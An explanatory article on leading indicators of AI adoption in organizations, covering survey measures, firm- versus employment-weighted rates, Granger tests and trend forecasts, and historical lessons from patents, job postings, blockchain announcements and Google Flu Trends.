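# Leading indicators of AI adoption in organizations

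## What adoption means and how a signal can be shown to lead it

A leading indicator of AI adoption is a data series that changes before organizations' use of AI does and helps predict that change. The idea comes from the study of recessions. In the mid-1930s, economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research institute, began to look for series that turn before the economy does, according to The Conference Board's *US LEI Chartbook* (2022). People who follow AI now read several public series as possible early signs of adoption: searches for AI products, press coverage of them, announcements by companies and AI vendors, the number of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, firms' survey answers, and the number of businesses that pay an AI vendor. Bodies that monitor AI for governance have good reason to want early notice, because preparing a rule takes longer than buying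 a software subscription.

Published AI adoption rates vary widely. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares a McKinsey survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in at least one business function, with the Ramp AI Index, the monthly share of businesses on the payments platform Ramp that pay for an AI product. The index stood at 55.9% in September 2026. At about the same time, the US Census Bureau's biweekly Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) found that 24.6% of US employers used AI, according to the running table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. All three figures can be right because they describe different populations of organizations at different stages between curiosity and routine use.

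### From interest to intensity

An organization that comes to depend on AI usually starts with interest, when somebody reads about a tool or looks it up. Next comes purchase, or a free account, and then first use, when a person does some work with the tool. If the tool proves useful, the organization builds it into its work processes and uses it regularly, which is integration. Intensity is how much AI the organization then uses, and analysts measure it in spending, active users or tokens (the word fragments vendors use to meter their models) per employee.

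An organization has adopted AI once it uses AI at all in its work, by whatever threshold the source sets. That threshold can change the measured adoption rate considerably, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows for the wording of survey questions. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and complains that this literature uses "adopting," "using," "investing" and "implementing" almost interchangeably and seldom states which of them the data record. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that datasets measure different things, such as building AI in-house or buying it, and can therefore lead to different conclusions.

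Researchers who studied earlier information technology divided adoption into finer stages, and Swanson describes several of their schemes in *How Is an IT Innovation Assimilated*. One runs from awareness through interest, trial and commitment to limited and then general deployment. Another continues after installation, through adaptation and acceptance to "routinization" and "infusion". Swanson's own account ends when people take the technology for granted and no longer think of it as separate from the work. A company that has reached that point may stop mentioning AI in job advertisements or annual reports because its use is no longer news, so these public signals could fall even as use deepens.

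Not all organizations pass through the stages in order. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used a special set of BTOS questions covering November 2025 to January 2026. It found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for tasks in 23% of firms. Some workers used AI where the firm had not formally adopted it, and some firms had adopted it without workers using it in their tasks. Most adopting firms (57%) used AI in three or fewer business functions. A firm with one AI experiment in marketing and a firm that runs its claims handling on AI each add one to the adoption count.

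The six public signals bear on different stages.

| Signal | What the number counts | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Search volume | Queries by anyone, at work or not | Interest |
| News coverage | Articles about AI | Interest, chiefly that of editors and readers |
| Company and vendor statements | Passages in filings, earnings calls and press releases | Interest or purchase; first use or integration where a company reports its own use |
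| Job postings | Advertisements that ask for AI skills | Preparation for integration |
| Firm surveys | Answers from one person at each firm | First use; integration or intensity where the questions go further |
| Payments | Transactions with AI vendors | Purchase; part of intensity, where the amount is known |

The entry for company statements covers two kinds of evidence. An operational disclosure, a passage in a filing where the company reports that it now uses AI itself for a stated purpose, is evidence about work processes, while a sentence about the promise of AI is at most evidence of interest. Payments are also an imperfect measure of use because, as Benaich points out, a company can use a free tool and leave no payment record, or pay for a subscription that its staff rarely open. Job postings probably overrepresent firms that build or adapt AI themselves, since a firm can buy a finished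 assistant without hiring anybody.

Interest comes before purchase, and purchase usually comes before integration, so the early stages are the natural place to look for leading indicators. But many organizations stop before integration. Fichman and Kemerer introduced the term "assimilation gap" in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (1999) for the difference between how many organizations have acquired a technology and how many have deployed it. Where the gap is wide, sales figures overstate how firmly established a technology is.

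### Counting firms and counting workers

Even after the stage of adoption is settled, the adoption rate depends on whether it is a share of firms or of workers. A firm-weighted rate is the share of firms that use AI. An employment-weighted rate is the share of workers employed at firms that use AI. The employment-weighted rate is higher because large firms use AI more and employ most American workers, even though most American firms are small.

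*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, gives the distribution of firms and of employment by firm size. The use rates come from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), in which the programmer Simon Willison averaged six BTOS surveys up to early October 2026.

| Workers at the firm | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
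|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 22% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

To get the firm-weighted rate, multiply each use rate by the share of firms and add the results: 20.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4, or about 22.5%. For the employment-weighted rate, multiply by the share of employment instead: 5.9 + 2.1 + 3.2 + 22.9, or about 34%. The answers from the firms are the same in both sums. (The 22% is a round figure for four smaller size bands, with rates between 21.1% and 23.8%. Their plain average of 22.6% would lift the first result to about 23% and leave the second at 34%.)

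Firms with 250 or more workers contribute less than half a percentage point to the firm-weighted rate but two thirds of the employment-weighted rate. If they all stopped using AI, the drop in the firm-weighted rate could be mistaken for noise between two surveys. Securities filings come from listed companies, many of them large, so a series built from filings could lead the employment-weighted rate closely and still miss a surge among small firms.

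The 34% is probably too low, because use also rises with size inside the top band, where the very largest companies employ the most people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. The ratio between those rates is 1.8, compared with 1.5 in the worked example. The ratio was larger when the technology was newer. In a 2018 survey, McElheran (2024), in *A.I. Adoption in America*, found that fewer than 6% of firms used any of five AI-related technologies, but just over 18% did after weighting by employment. Those technologies included automated guided vehicles, so the comparison is loose.

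An employment-weighted adoption rate measures the share of workers whose employer uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves. A bank with 50,000 employees and one team of AI users adds all 50,000 to the count. Allen therefore treats the 78% employment-weighted rate from a November 2025 survey of executives as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work. In a survey of individuals that month, 41% said they used generative AI for their jobs.

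Allen attributes a considerable part of the gap between the executives' 78% and the BTOS's 18% of firms to the different mix of firm sizes. But in the Census paper, weighting the BTOS answers by employment raises the share only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. Most of the rest probably comes from who answers each survey and what it asks.

### Leads, lags and false alarms

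A leading series changes before adoption does, a coincident series changes at about the same time, and a lagging series changes afterwards. The lead time is the interval between a change in the signal and the matching change in adoption. Which label applies to a series depends on the stage of adoption an analyst wants to predict. For example, payments to vendors coincide with purchase almost by definition, may lead integration by a year, and probably lag interest.

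A signal gives a false alarm when it rises or falls but adoption does not follow. Business-cycle indicators give false alarms too. In its release on the figures for December 2022, The Conference Board (2023) described its leading index for the US economy as "continuing to signal recession" and expected economic activity to shrink in the coming quarters, but no recession followed.

AI has had at least one similar episode. In September 2025 the asset manager Apollo Global Management reported, in the title of a chart of BTOS data, that AI adoption was trending down at large companies. The rate for firms with 250 or more workers had fallen from about 14% to about 12%. The Census Bureau broadened its question two months later, so the old and new rates can't be joined into one series. But under the new wording, Willison shows the rate for firms of this size rising from around 30% in February 2026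 to 40.7% in October, so the dip, whatever its cause, was not the start of a lasting decline.

A signal with a long lead and many false alarms may be worth less than one with a short lead and few. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, describes how the National Bureau scored its candidates on six criteria:

- the economic importance of what the series measures
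- how well the series measures it
- how consistently it leads
- how regularly its movements match those of the economy
- how smooth it is
- how promptly the figures appear

A series can lose up to 30 of the 100 points for regularity if it has extra movements that match nothing in the economy. It also scores lower for measurement if it has series breaks, which are changes in a question or method that make earlier and later figures incomparable.

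Leading series also tend to be less smooth than coincident ones. In Zarnowitz's scores for 1947 to 1980, the 47 leading series averaged 57 points out of 100 for smoothness, against 87 for the 18 roughly coincident series. An analyst can smooth a jumpy series with a moving average, but the average responds late and loses some of the lead time.

### Why rising series correlate

The spread of a new technology often follows an S-shape, and the usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

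a(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here a(t) is the share of organizations that have adopted by time t, K is the ceiling, m is the midpoint, the time when the share reaches half of K, and r sets the speed. Growth at any moment equals r × a × (1 − a/K). It is slow at first, when there are few adopters to copy, fastest at the midpoint, and slow again when few non-adopters remain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of households with an air fryer follows such a curve over ten years and reaches its midpoint after 3.5 years, while the share of firms that use AI follows another and reaches its midpoint after 6.5 years. Both curves have r = 0.8 per year. Although the two trends are unconnected, their correlation across eleven yearly readings is 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Almost any two things that rose over the same decade will correlate about as strongly. A chart on which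 AI news and AI use rise together is therefore very weak evidence that either predicts the other.

Comparing changes instead of levels removes much of the apparent relationship between the two invented series. Their yearly changes have a correlation of −0.25, because air fryers spread fastest while AI was still rare in firms, and had nearly stopped spreading by the time AI began spreading quickly.

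Looking at changes alone does not fully solve the problem, however. If the air fryer curve is shifted three years later, it matches the AI curve exactly except for the ceiling. An analyst who could choose the lag afterwards could therefore claim a perfect three-year lead. But one smooth rise is a single event, however many monthly readings it contains. Evidence of a real lead requires the signal to surge or stall and adoption to do the same some months later, more than once and after a similar interval. Failing that, the evidence has to come from forecasts recorded before the outcome was known.

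### The Granger test

The economist Clive Granger proposed the standard statistical version of such a test in 1969. An analyst predicts the change in adoption from adoption's own recent changes, then predicts it again with recent changes in the signal added. If the second set of predictions fits better, by more than chance would explain, the signal "Granger-causes" adoption. With Δa for the change in adoption and Δs for the change in the signal, the second prediction is

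Δa(t) = c + α₁Δa(t−1) + … + αₚΔa(t−p) + β₁Δs(t−1) + … + βₚΔs(t−p) + error

and the test asks whether the data rule out that every β is zero.

Despite the name, a positive result on a Granger causality test establishes precedence, not cause. A much-discussed new chatbot might push up searches within a week and company purchases three months later. Searches would then Granger-cause purchases even if no purchase had resulted from a search. A forecaster could still use searches to predict purchases until the relationship changed, for instance because employees started hearing about new tools from their employer and stopped looking them up.

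Short series are a harder problem. The Census Bureau's 2025 wording lasted for 24 surveys before the Bureau reworded the question again in October 2026. Twenty-four readings give 23 changes, and a test with three lags of each series can use 20 of them to estimate seven coefficients. Many of those changes are noise. Early in 2026, during a steady climb, the share of firms using AI fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two successive surveys. Part of such a movement arises because successive surveys go to different groups of firms. With so few observations and so much noise, a Granger test can easily miss a real lead.

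A Granger test can also find a lead that does not exist. An analyst who tries six signals at four different lags runs 24 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one significant result even if all six signals are worthless. Forecasters of output and inflation have also learned that a significant Granger statistic for past data is a poor guide to whether the same indicator will keep predicting. A more convincing procedure is to estimate the relation on the early part of the record, forecast the later part without looking at it, and count the misses.

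### The forecast to beat

Forecast errors are hard to judge without a standard of comparison. For a series that has been rising, the obvious standard is a forecast that the recent trend will continue, calculated by adding the latest change to the latest level. This forecast needs no data beyond the series itself. The BTOS figures that Kent Applied tabulates show how accurate it is. Averaging them in blocks of six surveys, each covering the full sample of firms once, gives four readings with the same question wording.

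| Survey periods ending | Firms using AI | Trend forecast | Miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 16, 2025 – Jan 25, 2026 | 17.85% | | |
| Feb 8 – Apr 19, 2026 | 18.88% | | |
| May 3 – Jul 12, 2026 | 20.75% | 19.92% | 0.83 |
| Jul 26 – Oct 4, 2026 | 23.27% | 22.62% | 0.65 |

A forecast of no change would have missed by 1.87 and 2.52 points, so the trend accounts for most of the movement. Both trend forecasts were too low, as expected on the lower half of a logistic curve, where each step is larger than the one before. Past the midpoint, the same method would give forecasts that are too high. A signal that only rises along with adoption adds nothing to the trend forecast. To be useful in April 2026, a signal would have had to show that adoption would rise faster over the next twelve weeks than over the last twelve, and by roughly how much.

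Two forecasts are too few to show whether any signal leads adoption, and because the wording has changed, the count of forecasts has to start again. Longer records exist for some of the signals and for other measures of adoption, and they can be tested the same way. A signal passes if forecasts that use it, made only with the figures available at the time, have smaller errors than forecasts that simply extend the past trend.

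## What moved first with earlier technologies

Records of databases, barcode readers and mobile phones go back decades. An analyst can look up when purchases, scientific papers, patents, news stories or job advertisements began to rise, and then see how widely organizations went on to use the technology. The data on AI do not yet cover enough years for that comparison. However, few of the studies of older technologies measure use inside organizations directly.

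### Software that companies bought but did not deploy

Fichman and Kemerer's *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, the 1999 paper that introduced the assimilation gap, measures and compares it for three software development technologies. These were relational databases, which store information in linked tables; fourth-generation languages, which let programmers write business applications in fewer lines than older languages needed; and computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which automate parts of design and programming. For each technology, Fichman and Kemerer drew one cumulative curve of the organizations that had acquired it and another of those that had deployed it, then calculated the size of the gap from the difference between the curves.

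The gap was very pronounced for CASE tools. It was more moderate for relational databases and fourth-generation languages, though still statistically significant.

A wide gap between purchase and use can mean that buyers are slow or that they have given up, and the two are hard to tell apart during a boom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total number of companies that have bought a tool reaches 10, 20, 40 and 70 in four successive years, and that every buyer deploys it two years after purchase. In the fourth year, 70 companies own the tool and 20 use it, so the gap is 50 even though no buyer has given up. If half of the buyers never deploy it, 10 companies use it in the fourth year and the gap is 60. If purchases then stop, the difference becomes obvious two years later, when there are 70 users in the first case and 35 in the second. An analyst has to follow the same buyers over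 time to tell delay from abandonment.

Fichman and Kemerer give two reasons why some technologies are prone to wide gaps. One is increasing returns to adoption: a technology becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it, because more trained staff and compatible products become available. Organizations may buy early because they expect others to follow. The other reason is that the technology is hard to learn. In their 1997 paper, *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations*, they call the burden of organizational learning a "knowledge barrier" and cite Attewell's suggestion that many organizations put off adoption until the barrier is lower. A technology with both properties attracts buyers before they can use it.

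Evidence on how long CASE tools took to learn was contradictory. Kemerer (1992) cites a survey in which more than a third of the users of one class of tools claimed full proficiency within one to two months, while companies that combined products from several vendors needed more than two years. According to an industry report that Kemerer quotes, buyers should expect half their normal productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and an improvement of 30 to 50% after that. On those figures, a company loses three months' worth of output in the first half-year and earns it back 18 to 22 months after starting, so a manager who judged the tool after a year would see only the loss.

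Buying and deploying are one pair of events that can define a gap, but Swanson quotes Fichman and Kemerer's remark that any two events in the process could define one. For AI, an analyst might measure the time from when a firm first pays a vendor to when most of its licensed staff use the product every week.

Economic effects took longer still to appear in official statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was missing from the productivity figures. A consensus on information technology's contribution to US growth came about 13 years later, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026). Part of the delay came from measurement, because the US Bureau of Economic Analysis did not count companies' software purchases as investment until 1999.

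### Papers, patents and news

Some signs of adoption may appear even before organizations buy a technology. In *Innovation Forecasting* (1997), Watts and Porter proposed that a maturing technology appears first in basic science journals, then in engineering publications, then in patents, and finally in newspapers. They matched each kind of source to a stage of research and development, with newspapers representing application. If this order held, an analyst could judge how close a technology was to practical use by checking which of these sources had begun to mention it.

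Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen (2011), in *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle*, tested the order on biodiesel, laser cladding (a process that coats metal surfaces) and the blue light-emitting diode (LED). They searched titles and headlines up to 2008 and noted the year each technology first appeared.

| Database | Biodiesel | Laser cladding | Blue LED |
|---|---|---|---|
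| Science journals | 1992 | 1980 | 1975 |
| Engineering publications | 1992 | 1981 | 1976 |
| US patents | 1995 | 1993 | 1988 |
| English-language news | 1992 | 2006 | 1983 |

Only laser cladding follows the proposed order. Biodiesel appeared in newspapers three years before it appeared in patents, and the blue LED made headlines five years before its name appeared in the title of a US patent. The first headline came in the same year as the first scientific paper for biodiesel, eight years later for the blue LED and 26 years later for laser cladding, so the sequence gives no usable lead time even where it is right.

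Järvenpää and colleagues attribute the differences to where each technology came from. Laser cladding grew out of science, so scientists wrote about it first. Biodiesel relied on conventional technology that farming organizations promoted, and it was a political topic from early on. With blue LEDs, industry knew what it wanted before researchers could make it. The first headline appeared in 1983, six years before researchers built the first blue LED of the type that manufacturers later sold, so anyone who took it as a sign of approaching application would have been much too early.

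The amount of news coverage was no better a guide. In their peak years, biodiesel had 3,496 news items and laser cladding had 16. The difference probably reflects the politics of fuel more than how many factories used each technology.

The test is rough. Only 11 US patents had laser cladding in the title, whereas another team found 580 patent records when it searched beyond titles and added European and Japanese databases. The news archive also holds far fewer newspapers for earlier years, which could make the first headline seem later than it was. These problems could shift individual dates, but they do not show that the order is fixed. Järvenpää and colleagues conclude that an analyst can determine the order for a given technology only afterwards. They did not collect figures on use, so even a confirmed sequence would have shown only that some signals precede others.

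### From patents to job postings

A much larger study, *The Diffusion of New Technologies* by Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), tracks technologies from patents to job postings. They started with about three million US patents filed from 1976 to 2014 and looked for two-word phrases that appeared in heavily cited patents but were not in common use before 1970. To separate technologies from new problems ("greenhouse gases") and management terms ("performance metrics"), they matched the phrases to Wikipedia pages and kept those whose pages had sections typical of a technology, such as "applications". They then kept only the phrases that had gone through a surge in patenting. That left 1,286 technologies, which they traced through 321,373 earnings calls (quarterly calls between a listed company's executives and its investors) and roughly 200 million online job postings.

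A technology's "emergence year" is the first year in which the number of patents that mention it, weighted by citations, reaches 100 and then grows by at least 10% a year for five years. By this measure, the personal computer emerged in 1982, machine learning in the early 1990s and the smartphone in 2001.

That definition is sensible for a historian, but a forecaster could not have used it at the time. It requires five further years of growth in a series smoothed with the values from two years on either side, so an analyst would have learned of an emergence about seven years late. The citations were also counted in 2018, so they include recognition that came long after the patent.

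Patents can still be many years early. *The Diffusion of Disruptive Technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same project, dated 29 technologies by earnings calls instead. It counted a technology as having emerged when the share of companies mentioning it first reached a tenth of its later peak. Hybrid electric vehicles emerged in 1995 by patents, while hybrid and electric cars emerged in 2007 by earnings calls. The two versions use somewhat different search phrases, so the 12-year gap is approximate. Machine learning took even longer to reach ordinary businesses. Its patents surged in the early 1990s, but Highfill and Samuels put the share of US companies using AI in 2018 at 3.4%, including companies that had only tested it. A lead of about 25 years is little help in deciding when to prepare a rule.

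Earnings calls and job postings moved much more closely together. Across the 29 technologies, the share of companies that mentioned a technology in earnings calls and the share of job postings that mentioned it had a correlation of 0.81. Part of that correlation arises simply because both shares rose over time for many of the technologies. Bloom and colleagues use it to validate their method and do not test which series moved first. For some technologies, the two series later diverged. Mentions of touch screens and of RFID (radio tags that identify goods) rose in earnings calls and then declined, presumably because the technologies had become too common to give any company an edge. GPS remained important in hiring after executives had stopped talking about it, so an analyst who took the decline in calls as a sign that companies were abandoning GPS would have been wrong.

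### Who posts the early jobs

A job posting is closer to actual work than a patent is, but it may come from a company that makes the technology or from one that uses it. Kalyani and colleagues found 51 million postings from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned a technology they were studying, and they read 1,000 of them. The technology was part of the job in 91% when they ignored the first and last 50 words, where employers tend to describe themselves, and in 80% when they included them. The jobs ranged from engineering virtual reality software to entering data on a touch screen.

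In a sample of larger firms, the companies that accounted for most of the early patents in a technology initially posted more than 20 times their normal share of the jobs that mentioned it. The jobs clustered in the cities where the inventors worked, and 57.1% of them were in effect graduate jobs, at a time when about 30% of American adults had a degree. The jobs later spread to other places and companies, but they spread slowly to less educated workers, and the graduate share was still 50.2% after 30 years.

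Job postings that involved using a technology spread across the country about 2.6 times as fast as those that involved researching, developing or producing it. This is the study's most useful result for forecasting adoption. A jump in total postings may show only that vendors are hiring. A growing share of postings from companies that neither invented nor sell the technology, for jobs that do not require a degree, is better evidence that organizations are using it. The distinction is hard to automate, though. When the team checked its keyword method by hand, it found that the method had correctly classified only 63% of the development jobs and 68% of the user jobs.

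The spread is also slow. Job postings would take 54 years to disperse fully across the United States according to the estimate that follows individual technologies over time, and 82 years according to another. Both estimates are extrapolated from about 30 years of data. They describe where employers are hiring and don't measure how many firms use a technology, and the postings don't show whether the vacancies were filled.

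### A forecast made from job postings

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions in the industries that use it. Economists usually identify one in hindsight. In *Could machine learning be a general purpose technology?* (2023), Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis instead used job postings to compare emerging technologies. They concluded that a cluster of machine learning and related data science technologies was relatively likely to become general-purpose.

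The forecast predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so later adoption data are a fair test of it. Highfill and Samuels combined several Census surveys and found that 5.2% of US companies used AI in 2022 and 4.4% in 2023. The decline may come from the switch between surveys with different questions, but either way the forecast had not come true within a year or so. By the autumn of 2026, about 23% of firms in the Census Bureau's biweekly survey used AI. The question had changed again by then, but the change in wording can't plausibly explain so large an increase.

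The ranking therefore looks right so far about how widely machine learning would be used. It was less useful on timing, because it compared technologies with one another and did not predict an adoption rate for any year. Much of the later growth also came through generative AI products that a firm can buy without hiring a data scientist, so the postings may have indicated the right technology but not how most firms would adopt it. A single correct pick is weak evidence for the method. The evidence would be stronger if the low-ranked technologies turned out to have stayed in narrow use.

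### Blockchain announcements in 2017 and 2018

Blockchain, the shared transaction ledger on which Bitcoin runs, is a clear example of failure. During 2017 the price of a bitcoin rose from about $1,000 to nearly $20,000, and some listed companies with no history in blockchain announced that they were moving into it. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (Cheng, De Franco and colleagues, 2019) studied companies' first blockchain announcements in Form 8-K filings, the reports that US companies must file promptly after a major event. It separated companies with existing blockchain activities from "speculative" ones, which described only vague plans.

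Investors bid up the speculative companies' shares in the days around the filing, but the gain disappeared over roughly the next month. The initial jump was larger when Bitcoin's price had been rising. A company could therefore profit from an announcement without building anything.

The best-known case is Long Island Iced Tea, a small drinks company that renamed itself Long Blockchain in December 2017. Its shares nearly tripled in a day. Nasdaq delisted the company the following year, and in 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission revoked the registration of its shares. The Commission said the blockchain business never became operational.

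Surveys taken at the time showed much less blockchain adoption than the announcements suggested. When the research firm Gartner polled chief information officers for 2018, 1% reported any blockchain adoption in their organizations, and 77% had no interest in the technology or no plans to look into it. Anyone who projected adoption from the number of announcements would have badly overestimated it, and could have found the error by asking organizations what they were using.

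Announcements can mislead in this way without being dishonest. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) draws on organizational research in which companies gain legitimacy by adopting the language of an expected practice, and can use this language before they adopt the practice itself. The same risk applies to what companies say about AI.

### The hype cycle

Many people would describe the blockchain episode with Gartner's "hype cycle", in which expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, collapse into disappointment, and recover gradually as users learn what the technology is good for. If technologies reliably followed that path, a collapse in press coverage would be a useful sign that productive use was coming next.

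Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases. They found inconsistencies in the company's reports and suggest that researchers keep the idea of hype but not necessarily the model. Expectations can overshoot, as they did for blockchain, but the curve is hard to use for prediction. It has no fixed time scale, and a technology in the trough looks the same whether it is about to recover or disappear.

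Mentions of a technology can also fall after it has succeeded completely, as probably happened with RFID in earnings calls. An analyst needs data on how much the technology is used to tell success from disappointment.

### Counting the technologies that failed

Most research on how technologies spread starts with technologies that did spread. *Managerial Fads and Fashions* criticizes this literature for a "proinnovation" bias, an assumption that innovations benefit those who adopt them, which makes it hard to study why organizations reject good innovations or adopt poor ones. The bias also makes leading indicators look more reliable than they are. A forecaster needs to know how often a surge in patents leads to success, and a sample of successful technologies can't show that, even if a surge preceded every one of them.

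Bloom and colleagues report how many of their patent phrases passed each step of selection.

| Two-word phrases | Number |
|---|---|
| New since 1970 and found in heavily cited patents | 35,063 |
| Also in more than 100 earnings calls | 2,181 |
| Also at least ten times as frequent at their peak as in 2002 | 305 |
| Also a clear name for a specific new technology, on a human reading | 105 |

Fewer than one phrase in a hundred reached the third row, and the median phrase came up in a single call. Counting every phrase that fell short as a false alarm would be unfair, because many are not names of technologies and others were already so common by 2002 that they could hardly have grown tenfold.

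The later version of the study allows a better estimate of the false-alarm rate, because all 1,286 technologies in it had a surge in patents. Of these, 276 (21%) came up in more than 100 earnings calls. If regular discussion among executives and investors counts as success, about four in five patent surges were false alarms. Patents preceded all 276 successes, so a study limited to those technologies would have found no false alarms.

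The four-in-five figure may be too high, because a technology might succeed without interesting investors. Hospitals everywhere use the pulse oximeter, the clip that measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, yet it came up in fewer than 100 calls. Or the figure could be too low, because the study may well have excluded failed technologies. It required each technology to have a Wikipedia page with a section on applications or uses, and few people write such a page about a technology that came to nothing.

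A fairer test would be to list every technology whose patents, news coverage or company announcements surged before a chosen date, including the forgotten ones, and then count the organizations using each one five or ten years later. Neither version of the patent study does this, because both measure outcomes only by what companies said and which jobs they advertised. Fichman and Kemerer measured deployment, but for only three technologies, all of which organizations had already bought in large numbers.

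## Search volume and news coverage

Search and news data are available within days, sooner than any other public signal. Surveys take longer because firms have to respond, and a listed company may describe its use of AI only once a year. But search and news data are also the furthest removed from work inside an organization, because they show interest, which often doesn't lead to adoption.

### What a Google Trends number is

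Most analysts who track searches use Google Trends, a free service that charts interest in a search term back to 2004. According to Google, it takes a sample of searches and divides the number that match the term by the total number of searches in the same place and period. It then rescales these shares to a range of 0 to 100, with the highest point on the chart at 100, so the chart shows relative interest rather than how many people searched.

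Suppose people in one country make 1 billion searches in January, including 10 million for a chatbot, and 1.2 billion in February, including 11 million for the chatbot. Searches for the chatbot rise by 10%, but their share of all searches falls from 1% to 0.92%, so the index falls from 100 to 92. If the share then reaches 2% in March, March becomes 100, because the index sets the highest share on the chart to 100, and the scores for January and February drop to 50 and 46. A score can therefore be interpreted only with the chart it came from, and two regions with the same score can have very different numbers of searches.

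The service is least reliable for rare searches. It shows low-volume terms as 0, and it adds random noise to protect privacy, which can produce spikes that don't reflect real searches. This limits its use for studying organizations, because the most informative queries, such as those about the price of a company-wide license, are probably rare.

### Predicting the present

*Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, by two Google employees, Choi and Varian (2011), is the best-known case for search as a predictor. They first forecast monthly US sales of motor vehicles and parts from past sales alone, then added searches related to trucks and car insurance from the first week of the month. This reduced the average error from 6.34% to 5.66% overall, and from 8.86% to 6.96% during the recession of 2007 to 2009. Across their examples, search data typically improved forecasts by 5 to 20%.

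"Predicting the Present with Google Trends" uses searches to help estimate current sales before official figures come out. Searches made in early June, for example, can help estimate June sales, which are reported in July. Choi and Varian do not claim to predict the future, although they think searches can precede purchases that consumers plan well in advance. The delay is short for US data on AI adoption, because the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) publishes results every two weeks. Search data could be more useful in a country that asks firms about AI once a year.

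Results for new claims for unemployment benefits were less stable. An earlier Google post, *Predicting Initial Claims for Unemployment Benefits*, reported that search data cut the average error by 15.74%. In the 2011 paper, search data raised the average error from 3.37% to 3.68%, but reduced it during the recession and around all four turning points that Choi and Varian picked out. This is the best argument for watching searches, because a forecast that extends the recent trend fails at turning points. However, Choi and Varian could see the turning points in the finished series, while a forecaster who does not know that a turn is coming cannot tell whether to trust the searches or the trend.

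Later work has not always confirmed the gains. *Nowcasting unemployment rate and new car sales in south-western Europe* found that search data improved estimates of current unemployment in Portugal, France and Italy, three of the four countries it covered. It found little evidence that the data improved predictions of car sales, one of Choi and Varian's successes.

Search data is also hard to test fairly in practice. The economist Simon van Norden, whom Varian quotes in *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?*, objected that the historical values available now differ from those available in the past. Sampling alone makes the figures vary by a few percent from day to day, so an analyst has to save a copy of the data with every forecast.

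### Hybrid cars and industrial robots

Car sales and benefit claims are established series, but AI is still spreading. *A study of the method using search traffic* (Jun, Yeom and Son, 2014) applied search data to the adoption of a technology that was also new, the hybrid car. It compared searches for the technology's name with searches for a brand and searches that included a product attribute. Someone who searches for "hybrid car" may only be curious, while someone who searches for a brand is probably closer to buying. *Forecasting new product diffusion using both patent citation and web search traffic* (Lee, Choi and Sohn, 2018) reports that work by Jun and co-authors found searches for a brand more significant than patents or news in explaining its sales.

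Lee and colleagues then compared a consumer product with a business one. They modeled US sales of hybrid cars and industrial robots from 2004 to 2014, starting with the Bass model, a standard account of diffusion in which some people buy on their own initiative and others imitate earlier buyers. They then added patent citations and Google searches to the model. Searches improved short-term predictions for hybrid cars but did little to explain robot sales. Searches for industrial robots declined throughout the period, and their correlation with sales was −0.39.

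Even the success with hybrid cars is weak evidence. Lee and colleagues had at most 22 half-yearly readings. They tested 128 combinations of lags, from 16 for patents and eight for searches, and chose among them by the size of the error. With so few readings, one of those combinations could fit well by chance.

The robots are the more relevant case for AI in organizations, but one business product is not enough to show whether searches predict adoption. A manufacturer that wants robots may start by calling a supplier, and even if its engineers do search, they are few compared with the students, hobbyists and investors who look up the same words. Searches might better predict adoption of office AI tools, because employees often try them as consumers first.

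### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the standard example of how search data can mislead. It used searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, a figure that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with a delay of about two weeks. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's. The estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

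Part of the problem was how Google chose the search terms. Its engineers searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some will match by chance. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which follow the flu season but are unrelated to flu. The first version partly tracked winter rather than flu, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

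Google revised its flu model that year, but the search engine kept changing. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 it reported that it was returning possible diagnoses for symptom searches such as "fever" and "cough". These changes probably increased the searches that the model counted as signs of illness. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold closely tracked the model's errors. Alarming news coverage, which many people blamed, may have contributed in the 2012–13 season but cannot explain two years of overestimates.

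A much simpler forecast, based on the CDC's own earlier reports and the time of year, would have done better than Google's, whose average error was 56% larger. Combining the two sources worked best, with an average error about 25% lower than that of the CDC-based forecast alone. So the searches were useful, but only to an analyst who kept correcting them against a reliable measure.

Both causes apply to AI. An analyst can choose among thousands of product names and phrases but has far fewer measurements of adoption to match them against than there were of flu. Search engines are also changing quickly as companies build AI answers into them, so a change in searches for an AI product may reflect a redesigned results page.

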